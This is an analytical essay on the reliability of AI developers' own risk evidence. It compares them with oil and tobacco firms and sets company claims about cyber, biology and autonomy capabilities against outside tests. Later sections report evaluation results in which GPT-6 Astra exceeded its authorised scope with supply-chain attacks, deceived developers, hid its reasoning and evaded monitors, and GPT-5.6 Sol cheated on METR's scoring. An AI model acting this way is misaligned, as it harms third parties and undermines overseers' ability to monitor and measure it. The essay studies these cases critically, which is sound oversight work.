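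Secrecy explains less of this case than people often assume. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that ExxonMobil chose not to disclose its findings, and the company did mark one 1982 briefing as proprietary. But half of the 16 forecasts appeared in peer-reviewed publications, including the most accurate one, from 1985. Scientists could read this research, yet in 2000 ExxonMobil bought an advertisement in the *New York Times* that cast doubt on climate models. A company can therefore mislead the public about research it has already published.

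The people who documented this have their own interests. Supran and Oreskes disclosed in the paper that they had provided expert input to lawsuits against oil companies and supported campaigns urging investors to sell shares in those companies. The University of Miami's record of the study lists a grant from the Rockefeller Family Fund. These ties are a good reason to check the calculations, which other researchers can do because the documents and temperature records are public.

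### How far the comparison with AI goes

Critics were comparing technology companies with cigarette makers before the current argument over AI risk. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2020), by Abdalla and Abdalla, looks at how both industries influenced academic research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in polluting the evidence to deny risks and delay action. It asks readers to guess which of several quotations are about AI regulation and which come from defenders of tobacco and fossil fuels.

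The comparison with other industries fits AI companies that call the evidence too thin to justify rules, but it fits poorly for a company such as Anthropic, which warned its own investors of existential risks. Tobacco and oil companies had a fairly constant interest in denying harm, so sceptical readers knew which way to correct their claims. An AI company's interest varies with its audience, so readers can't use Cochrane's ratio of 1.27 to discount a system card.

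The evidence from medicine applies best when a developer reports on its own safeguards. Like a drug maker testing a drug, the developer wants the product to work, and it can choose a weak test or leave out the attempts that failed. The comparison between ExxonMobil's private and public statements is useful whether a developer warns the public or reassures it. A researcher would need internal documents to check whether the developer privately judged the risk to be lower than its warnings suggested, or higher than its reassurances suggested.

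Measuring accuracy is much harder in AI. Climate researchers could compare forecasts with measured temperatures, and doctors can count heart attacks. AI researchers have few settled measures of harm, so they mostly rely on something like a surrogate outcome. A high score on a virology exam may indicate that a model could help someone make a weapon, but nobody has established how well the exam predicts that.

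Researchers might still be able to adapt Oostrom's method by having the developer and an outsider give the same model the same test. The paired results in *Evaluation Cards* would be a starting point, but there is so little detail about the developers' tests that a researcher could easily mistake differences in method for the effect of self-interest.

AI models also change faster than drugs. Wyeth compared Effexor with Prozac over 15 years, and the molecules stayed the same. An AI developer may replace a model within months and change its safeguards even more often. Such changes can spoil a study, as happened with research on social media. In 2020, Meta and academic researchers ran a pre-registered study of how its platforms affected American democracy. During the study, Meta introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, which the researchers did not disclose when they published.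 Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to factories only while somebody measures the pollution. Pre-registering an AI test would therefore help only if outsiders also knew which version of the model and its safeguards the researchers had tested.

Meta's research also shows how a company can apply different standards to favourable and unfavourable results. One internal study of well-being counted a benefit as significant if its p-value was below 0.1. In the 2020 collaboration, leaving the platform reduced votes for Donald Trump by 2.6 per cent, with a p-value of 0.015. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the p-value rose to 0.076, so the researchers reported no significant effect. The correction is good practice, but the result would still have passed the looser standard Meta used for benefits. AI developers that report "no significant uplift" could also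 apply a stricter threshold to unfavourable results, and readers can check by comparing it with the threshold used for the model's strengths.

Because AI changes quickly, outsiders can check a developer's prediction about next year's models a year later, whereas Exxon's 1982 forecast took decades to test. These checks could build a record of which companies forecast capabilities well.

The older cases may also make people too optimistic that independent scientists will eventually learn what companies know about their own risks. Academic and government scientists could measure the atmosphere without an oil company's permission, and their forecasts were about as good as Exxon's. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology research to a world in which only oil companies had the climate data. If an AI developer used its unreleased models and customer records to make forecasts as good as Exxon's,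 then contradicted them in public, outsiders might have no forecasts of their own to expose the contradiction.

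## What do AI companies research, and what do they leave out or withhold?

AI companies hold most of the records of how people use their models, so outsiders' ability to learn about the models' effects depends heavily on what the companies choose to study and publish. Researchers have measured those choices by counting papers and by grading the reports that accompany new models. They can use such counts to find missing subjects but can rarely tell why a subject is missing, because a study that a company never ran looks the same to outsiders as one it ran but did not publish.

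### What the companies study

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared research from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with research from six American universities. It classed 1,178 of 9,439 papers on generative AI, which produces text or images, as work on safety or reliability. The papers were published between January 2020 and March 2025. The companies' safety research increasingly concentrated on testing and on alignment, which means getting a model to behave as people intend. Most of this work takes place before a model's release. The companies' interest in bias had waned, leaving that subject largely to universities.

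Safety in general accounted for 16 per cent of the companies' generative-AI papers, compared with 12 per cent of the universities'. But Strauss and colleagues found a gap in research on what happens once people are using a product. They searched titles and abstracts for eight high-stakes topics and found them in 4 per cent of all the companies' generative-AI papers and 6 per cent of the universities', including papers unrelated to safety in both totals. Joint papers count in proportion to each institution's share of the authors.

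| Topic | Company papers (of 1,527) | University papers (of 3,578) |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 9 (0.6%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Misinformation | 8 (0.5%) | 53 (1.5%) |
| Finance | 9 (0.6%) | 36 (1.0%) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts | 24 (1.6%) | 28 (0.8%) |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 6 (0.4%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 (0.3%) | 16 (0.4%) |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 (0.5%) | 15 (0.4%) |
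| Copyright | 2 (0.1%) | 3 (0.1%) |

The difference between 4 and 6 per cent comes entirely from medicine, misinformation and finance. Companies devoted a slightly larger share of their output than universities did to the other five topics combined. They wrote about accuracy twice as often as universities, probably because inaccurate models are hard to sell. Some of the universities have medical schools, so expertise may explain part of the gap in medicine.

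Very few papers from either companies or universities dealt with the ways a model can influence its users, and none covered addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots. By then, the chatbot company Character.AI faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

The study's methods leave room for error. An OpenAI language model helped select the safety papers and assigned each to a single category, so the finding about alignment and testing depends partly on how the model sorted them. It classified several studies of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter and agree with its user, as alignment. The 4 and 6 per cent figures come from keywords, which can miss relevant papers. Strauss and colleagues' medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", and a paper on diagnosing patients might use none of them. The study also leaves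 out system cards, in which developers do discuss persuasion.

A newer count suggests that the neglect continued after March 2025. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched about 18,000 papers from the leading AI conferences of 2025. They found more than 2,000 on AI safety, but only 10 on harm to users' thinking or mental health and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising. They also searched the technical documents for seven American and Chinese model families. Developers regularly discussed hate speech, illegal content and malicious use, but paid much less attention to overreliance. This count also relies on keywords, but the search would have to miss a great many papers for the conclusion to be wrong.

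### What they report at release

Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers issued with new models and 248 later sources, 211 of which were written entirely by outsiders. They rated how fully each covered seven social impacts: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. A 0 meant the source didn't address the impact, and a 3 meant it gave enough detail to understand the test. First-party reports averaged 0.77, while third-party ones averaged 2.64.

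The method probably explains part of this difference. The researchers found outside studies by searching for work on each impact, so a paper on bias was unlikely to score 0 for bias, whereas a developer's report counted whether or not it mentioned the subject. The scores also measure how well a test was described, not how good the test was. Even so, outsiders supply most of the detailed evidence on bias, sensitive content and unequal performance.

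Outsiders can't fill every gap. A university can test a model for bias, but it can't count the workers who labelled the training data or find out which countries they worked in. Only 8 per cent of the release reports covered these workers, and outsiders had published almost nothing about them. Estimates of a model's energy use and cost also depend on figures from the developer, such as the amount of computing power used.

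Ten people from organisations that build models discussed these omissions in interviews in September 2025. One, from a for-profit developer, said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". They also said that bias was something "we downplay" in the current political climate. Another called the environment a touchy subject and said that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Others mentioned staff shortages and the time needed to design a new test. The sample is small and anonymous, but the remarks about politics and image go against the speakers' interests, so they are more believable than those about staff and time.

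The Foundation Model Transparency Index grades companies on 100 items, from their training data to their effect on the economy. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies and reported that the average had fallen from 58 in 2024 to about 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Meta were in a middle group that averaged 36.

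The fall in the average probably overstates how much the companies changed, because the researchers had also revised the items, added companies such as xAI, and looked up the information themselves for six companies. But most of the companies graded in both years also lost points, including Anthropic (5), Google (6), OpenAI (14) and Meta (29). A few had clearly stopped publishing information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

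Companies said least about their training data, their computing power, how people use their models, and the effects of that use. They published many tests of capabilities and risks, but often without enough detail for anyone to repeat them. None adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data, so readers can't tell whether a model solved a problem or repeated an answer from its training data.

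Many companies outside the AI industry say even less. *Unmitigated?* (2026) estimates that 62 per cent of the world's 1,000 largest companies publicly acknowledge no AI risk, and that companies in the information sector acknowledge the most. Companies that experts considered most responsible for addressing a risk were no more likely than others to mention it.

### Why a subject goes missing

A company may leave out a subject because publishing would hurt the company or because nobody there knows how to measure the harm, while outsiders may leave it out because they lack the data. Looking at who has not published on the subject, and since when, helps identify the reason.

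Energy use is the clearest case of a gap caused by incentives. Release reports from the third quarter of 2022 scored an average of 2.25 out of 3 for reporting environmental impact, and those from the third quarter of 2025 averaged 0.18. Different developers released models in the two periods, but Reuel and colleagues also saw reporting decline within the same companies. Developers that once published these figures still know how to produce them. Their one partial excuse is that some cloud providers won't tell them exactly where a data centre is, and emissions depend on the local power supply.

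IBM's score also shows that a company can publish much of what others leave out. IBM sells mainly to businesses, as do all three of the index's highest scorers. Business customers may insist on information that the public doesn't ask for, which would give these companies a commercial reason to disclose it.

Commercial incentives don't fully explain these gaps, because organisations with nothing to sell leave out much the same things. Non-profit developers scored an average of 0.56 for their release reports, the same as companies, and government developers scored an average of 0.36. One interviewee thought non-profits evaluated less widely because they had less money. Developers also lack reliable measures of privacy and the treatment of data workers, so even those willing to report on these topics would struggle to do it well.

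Harm from long use has several causes. Chalkidis and Søgaard point out that dependence is hard to identify in its early stages, unlike a violent answer, which is visible on the screen. A company could look for dependence in its conversation logs, which universities mostly can't see. But Strauss and colleagues note that such logs can also expose the company to lawsuits, so it has a reason not to study the harm even though it is best able to. The lack of logs doesn't fully excuse universities, which could recruit volunteers and follow them for several months.

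Strauss and colleagues also attribute the gap to a philosophy in which the model itself is the source of danger and catastrophe is the main concern. If they are right, part of the gap reflects sincere belief. The number of alignment papers doesn't show whether belief or commercial interest drives the research, because alignment research makes a model both less likely to misbehave and easier to sell.

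### Disputes over withheld research

Former employees are often the only people who can say that a company held back a study. Tom Cunningham, an economics researcher, left OpenAI in September 2025. He described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and serving as the company's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which summarises a WIRED investigation. Unnamed sources said the company had grown more reluctant to publish work on job losses and preferred favourable findings, such as a report that its products saved users 40 to 60 minutes a day. At least one other member of the team had left.

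OpenAI denied suppressing anything, and a spokesperson said it had expanded its economic research since hiring its first chief economist the year before. In an internal message, its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote that the company should talk about hard subjects but that, as the leading actor in AI, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes". Kwon comes close to conceding that OpenAI applies a different standard from a university's, although a company could hold that view and still publish bad news. The accusation is also vague, because eWeek identified no particular finding that OpenAI blocked.

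The accusations against Meta are more specific, although they concern its virtual-reality products, not its AI models. Two former researchers, Cayce Savage and Jason Sattizahn, testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2025. Savage said Meta had told her not to study what kinds of harm children were experiencing. Sattizahn said he was ordered to erase evidence about children in Germany being solicited, according to WCPO's *Whistleblowers say Meta hid harms to children on its virtual reality platforms*.

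Meta replied that the claims rested on "selectively leaked internal documents" and that it had approved nearly 180 studies on subjects including young people's safety and well-being. Sattizahn called this a "lie by avoidance", according to MyJoyOnline. Meta also said it had no blanket ban on research about children under 13. *Questions for the Record for Cayce Savage* (Savage, 2025) rejected Meta's response as untruthful.

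Both companies answered a complaint about selection by pointing to how much research they do, which doesn't address the complaint. Milgrom's argument about reporting the most favourable items implies that a company with 180 studies has more to choose from than one with ten. Meta's statement about a blanket ban could also be true even if its lawyers had stopped particular studies. However, the accusers chose which documents to leak, and a researcher may not know why a manager dropped a project. The testimony carries somewhat more weight than a press statement because lying to Congress is a crime, but only the files could show what Meta deleted.

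Google DeepMind reportedly restricted publication for competitive reasons. The Financial Times, citing seven current and former DeepMind scientists, reported in April 2025 that the laboratory had made it harder to publish, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) describes new rules that included a six-month embargo on certain papers and a requirement for several approvals. Strauss and colleagues' data are consistent with these reports, since DeepMind's output of papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024. But over those years DeepMind was also turning from a pure research laboratory into the home of Google's Gemini models, so its scientists may have had less time to write papers.

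Researchers said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. These claims matter more for threat assessment than an embargo on a new training method, which protects a trade secret and gives the public little information about risk. Rival developers have the skills and computing power to check each other's models, and few outsiders have both. If developers keep such findings to themselves, the public loses one of the better checks available.

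A company can also withhold information by publishing it late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025 without a model card, the short safety document it had promised governments it would provide. It told Fortune (2025) on 2 April that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming", but a week later it had still not published one. OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research weeks after launch. A late report may be accurate, but customers have to decide whether to use the model before they can read it.

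These disputes became public because someone spoke about them. Employees with more to lose or less legal protection may stay silent, so the number of known cases is a poor guide to how often companies withhold research.

### Industry money and academic research

Many university researchers, who would be well placed to study what companies leave out, work with the industry or depend on its technology. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025) covers almost 59,000 papers on language processing and found that 28 per cent had at least one author from industry. Fewer than 3 per cent had only industry authors, so about nine in ten of the papers with an industry author also had a co-author from elsewhere.

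Direct funding is less common. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers at top AI conferences that acknowledged industry funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. Public bodies and non-profits remained the main funders, so industry does not pay for most academic AI research, at least through grants that researchers disclose.

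Undisclosed ties may be a larger problem. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) used public records to look for connections that authors should have declared, such as past funding or joint work with a company. It found them for 49 per cent of papers, but readers could have identified a tie to industry from the paper alone in only 20 per cent. The rate may differ in AI research, but the result suggests that counts based on authors' declarations will be too low.

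Even the researchers who grade the companies have such ties. Kevin Klyman, one of the Transparency Index's lead authors, took a job at Google in October 2025. Some of Reuel's co-authors had worked on models that the study examined. Both papers disclose these ties, and the index's team had finished scoring before Klyman moved.

Computing power may give companies more influence than grants do. In 2021 the US government spent $1.5 billion on non-defence academic research into AI, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone, according to *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). By 2024, industry produced 90 per cent of notable AI models. Academics who can't afford to build a leading model have to study one that a company sells or gives away, on terms the company sets. A policy manager interviewed for *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) said that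 much of the evidence comes from companies with business reasons to make their models look extremely robust. In response, the manager's organisation funds student fellowships at universities.

Chalkidis and Søgaard argue that the industry has captured academic research, meaning that universities now follow its choice of subjects. Their data only partly support this, because they found a similar emphasis at a conference on fairness and accountability that welcomes criticism of AI, where false or unreliable information was the dominant topic. Academics may simply prefer problems with ready-made data sets that lead quickly to a publication, a habit that Chalkidis and Søgaard also mention.

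Better pay and data can be enough to draw academic economists to AI companies. A few dozen economists have taken jobs at the big AI developers, where even fairly junior posts can pay $300,000 a year, according to *Meet the world's top AI-pilled economists*, an Economist article carried by Hindustan Times. The article warns that they are likely to face pressure to make AI look useful and safe. In June 2026 OpenAI began a programme to fund outside economists, which Republic World's *OpenAI Wants Economists to Study AI's Real Impact on Jobs and Businesses* describes as support for independent research. How independent the research is will depend on whether the economists can publish unwelcome results without OpenAI's approval.

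But most economists who stayed at universities were not studying AI much anyway. Many doubt that it will transform the economy, and official statistics contain little data on it. One prominent academic told The Economist that very few colleagues had tried to speak to Anthropic or OpenAI.

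## Do outside tests of dangerous capabilities agree with the developers' own?

Few academics speak to the leading AI companies, but a handful of outside testers examine the companies' models, sometimes before release. Readers can compare these testers' results with the developers' claims, although this is often harder than it looks.

A comparison is fair only if both sides tested the same version of the model, had the same safeguards on or off, set the same task and used the same scoring rule. A difference in any of these can change the result even if neither side made a mistake. Developers keep training a model after they first show it to testers, so the two sides may test different checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training) under the same name. Testers turn the safeguards off to measure what the model can do, since a test with them on measures only what a customer could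 get out of it.

A developer and an outside tester can also correctly report different scores for the same model if they let it use different numbers of tokens, the fragments of text it reads and writes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) limits models to 2.5 million tokens on its standard set of hacking exercises so that results stay comparable from year to year. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reliably solved five of the six longest exercises under this limit, and solved the sixth on every attempt when AISI removed the limit.

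### Mythos Preview and its sceptics

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, a programme to secure important software. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities (flaws unknown to a program's developers), including some in every major operating system and web browser. In May, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, written for Anthropic by Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), called the model's skill at turning flaws into working attacks a "step-change".

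Outsiders could not check the count because Anthropic declined to describe the flaws that had not yet been repaired, which made up more than 99 per cent of the total. Withholding the details was responsible, but a company with an inflated count would also have withheld them.

Sceptics soon raised three objections, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines. GPT-5.5 seemed about as good as Mythos Preview on many tests, and its launch had caused no catastrophe. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. The maintainers of curl, a heavily audited piece of software, received five findings from Mythos Preview, of which one was a minor flaw and four were false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that the model did better than the AI tools that had already checked the code.

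AISI had meanwhile run its own tests, including a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it thought would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI would not say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

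In May the institute published results for a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, which finished the same exercise in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulation, which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise from three completions to six could easily be chance on its own (Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.37), but the results from the second simulation and other tests also suggest that the newer checkpoint is more capable.

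The difference between checkpoints also explains much of the disagreement over whether GPT-5.5 equals Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 completed the 32-step exercise in 3 of 10 attempts, as did the early Mythos Preview checkpoint. According to Epoch AI, people who found the two models equal were often comparing GPT-5.5 with that checkpoint. Project Glasswing's members had received the stronger checkpoint.

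Epoch combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index and found the stronger version of Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Most of these benchmarks measure how well a model exploits flaws, so the result supports Anthropic's claim about exploitation. However, the index isn't fully independent of the companies, because some scores come from developers' own system cards and one of the four tests behind much of Mythos Preview's lead was Anthropic's.

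The claim about finding flaws is much less certain. Across 21 notable organisations, publicly recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to people looking for flaws, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE's result doesn't settle this either, because recognising a flaw that somebody has already found may be far easier than finding it. A better test would give the older and newer models the same code and budget.

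Anthropic therefore seems to have been right about the more dangerous of the two skills. But the sceptics were right that models before Mythos Preview could already find a great many flaws, a fact that Anthropic's announcement made easy to overlook.

### How capable is GPT-6 Astra?

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and rated it Critical for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that threshold. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the rating means that the model, given suitable tools and access, can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to attack them without step-by-step direction.

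OpenAI's own evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of attacking known flaws in a web browser's software. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a private version from 20 more recent flaws. It reported that Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this version too, and used two previously unknown flaws. Irregular, an outside firm given access before launch, also found a large improvement. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra beat Sol on easy, medium and hard challenges against real software and hardware, but that neither model solved any in the top tier, Elite.

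AISI's strongest evidence came three months later from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that the institute had spent five months building, with proper security and no deliberately planted way in. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the institute predicted no model released in 2026 would break in. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of the runs it completed, and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

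This supports OpenAI's rating, but less completely than the scores suggest. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists the institute's caveats: the models' safeguards were off, no human or AI security team was responding to the attack, one important Windows protection didn't work in the simulation, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal systems without breaking in from outside. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. OpenAI's definition also refers to "many" well-protected systems, but Zero Energy is only one simulated company.

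Still, the institute's experience is some evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI chose the word "Critical" to impress customers. The institute had no model to sell, and it had underestimated what Astra could do.

### Does Astra stay within its limits?

The two sides agree much less about Astra's behaviour. OpenAI described it as better aligned than Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. OpenAI's figures for one evaluation showed that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*.

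AISI found nearly the reverse. It gave the models a security test in a simulated environment and watched for supply chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that other people rely on. Astra completed such an attack on software outside the scope of the test in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented people to deceive the software's developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally completed an attack.

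Astra often requested permission first, which the older models never did. In reply, it received an automated instruction to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval, even after writing in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

Both results could be correct, because the tasks were different. Sol may also have completed fewer attacks partly because it was worse at them. Completing an attack takes both willingness and skill, so if two models are equally reckless, the more capable one can complete more attacks. Skill can't be the whole explanation, because Astra also engaged more often in several kinds of unsanctioned activity. AISI thought the main limitation of its results was that Astra may have behaved differently after spotting signs that the environment was a simulation. The cyber classifiers that OpenAI uses to block such activity were switched off.

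OpenAI's evaluations had limitations too. Six days after publishing the system card, the company revised it to clarify which tests it had built after training the model and how one of them related to that training. This matters because a model may do well in situations like those it was trained on and badly in others. The revised card also says that observing no failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

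The company also reported that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But it says in the same card that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its written reasoning, and can sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors when told to try. Some of the drop in flags could therefore come from monitors missing more misbehaviour. The non-profit METR (2026) anticipated this problem when it evaluated Sol in June. It found Sol's obvious misbehaviour reassuring because it showed that OpenAI could detect such behaviour, and said that a much better-behaved successor might have learned to hide its misbehaviour.

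OpenAI disclosed the outside findings in its system card, which describes independent tests in which Astra attempted simulated supply chain attacks. Socket points out that the launch announcement left these tests out. The announcement presented Astra as the better-behaved model, so someone who read nothing else would have had no reason to suspect that any test had found otherwise.

### Biology and the meaning of a precaution

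In 2025 both Anthropic and OpenAI began applying stricter biological safeguards as a precaution, Anthropic with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI with ChatGPT agent. Each company said, in effect, that it could no longer rule out that its model would give a novice serious help towards a biological weapon, though neither had established that it would.

The best outside evidence is a randomised trial that began a few weeks after Anthropic's decision. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with almost no laboratory experience eight weeks in a real laboratory. The tasks modelled the work of producing a virus, using a harmless stand-in. Half the participants could use only the internet, and the others could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers off. The staff who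 judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio (the first rate divided by the second) was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with anything from AI cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

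The interval is wide because almost everyone failed. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without AI and 40 per cent with it. They calculated that a trial with so few successes would detect a doubling of the odds of success from using the models only about 36 per cent of the time.

The lack of a significant result is only weak evidence that the models make no difference. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the models double the odds and that they make no difference. The trial has a 64 per cent chance of finding nothing significant if the models double the odds, and about a 95 per cent chance if they make no difference. By Bayes' rule, learning only that the result was not significant should lower the reader's belief in a doubling from 50 to about 40 per cent. The actual counts slightly favoured the group without AI, which justifies a somewhat larger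 drop.

Other measures in the trial, however, favoured the AI group. More of its members succeeded at growing cells (68.8 per cent, compared with 55.3 per cent), and they did so about six days sooner. The group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled all the tasks in an analysis they devised after the trial, AI appeared to raise success on a typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. These results suggest modest uplift and make a very large effect unlikely for the models and novices in the trial.

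The trial is a fairly close check on Anthropic's decision, since Opus 4 was among the models available. It does not support the claim that a model of that generation could turn ordinary students into virologists. Published evidence like the companies' own had also overstated how much models would help. Models were beating experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge, but participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

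However, the trial doesn't show that the precaution was a mistake. A company that applies safeguards whenever it sees a one-in-ten chance of serious danger should expect them to prove unnecessary nine times out of ten. To show that the company exaggerates, a critic would need a series of cases in which the danger almost never appeared, or evidence that the company never believed its own estimate.

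The result is even weaker evidence about models released since. By the end of 2026 the companies were selling much more capable models, and people had more practice using them. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their estimate as a worst case, because such changes, along with extra tools built around the models, could alter the result. Some participants may also have underused the models, since 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture for the model to examine. An attacker with more time, training or determination might get more out of the same model.

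Almost no single result can contradict a precautionary rating, which is a weakness in a threat assessment. The companies could reduce this problem by saying in advance what evidence would persuade them to lower a rating. Otherwise, readers can't tell whether a company is waiting for better evidence or keeping the rating because it makes the company sound powerful and responsible.

### One set of runs, three answers

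METR measures how independently a model can work by its time horizon, the length of task (in the time a skilled person would need) that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it calculated three values for GPT-5.6 Sol from the same runs:

| How METR treats cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Attempts discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
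| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden code that revealed the expected answer. In others, it put something in its draft submissions that would reveal the secret tests METR would use to judge them.

The rule for scoring cheating can greatly change the result. Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails three. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success. Discarding the four leaves three successes in six, or 50 per cent. In Sol's case, discarding the cheating attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain.

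METR's usual rule of counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who wants to know how much honest work a model will do. But it may understate danger, because a model that cheated on a task might also have been able to solve it properly, and because breaking into the marking system is itself a worrying skill. Counting every cheat as a success may overstate the danger. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

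Even the usual rule gives wide intervals. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes. But for Sol, the choice of rule changed the estimate by a factor of more than 20. A developer free to choose its own rule could describe Sol as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 or as able to do nearly seven weeks of human work unaided. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* bases the comparison with Opus 4.6 on the lowest estimate.

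METR still concluded that Sol could not fully automate AI research. Its own measurement had failed, so it relied on the general trend in AI and on other test scores that OpenAI had supplied. METR's agreement that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is therefore only partly independent of the company.

### Can AI do AI research?

Anthropic publishes a measure of its own progress towards automated research. In September 2026 it said that Claude, under human supervision, "led" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

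Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested something closer to a researcher's whole job. They gave an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two good unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 of model usage and more money for computing. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded what the agent wrote as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

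Both graders rejected the agents' work, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without help, and their first ideas resembled those the human authors had started with. They struggled when those ideas failed. They dropped the ambitious versions within ten hours, tested what remained on small or artificial data, and answered criticism by adding qualifications. Both left more than half of the $3,000 budget unspent. Their own AI reviewers never recommended acceptance, but neither agent started over in response.

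The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way, so they may have been harsh. Two papers are also a tiny sample. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and saw nearly all the same failures.

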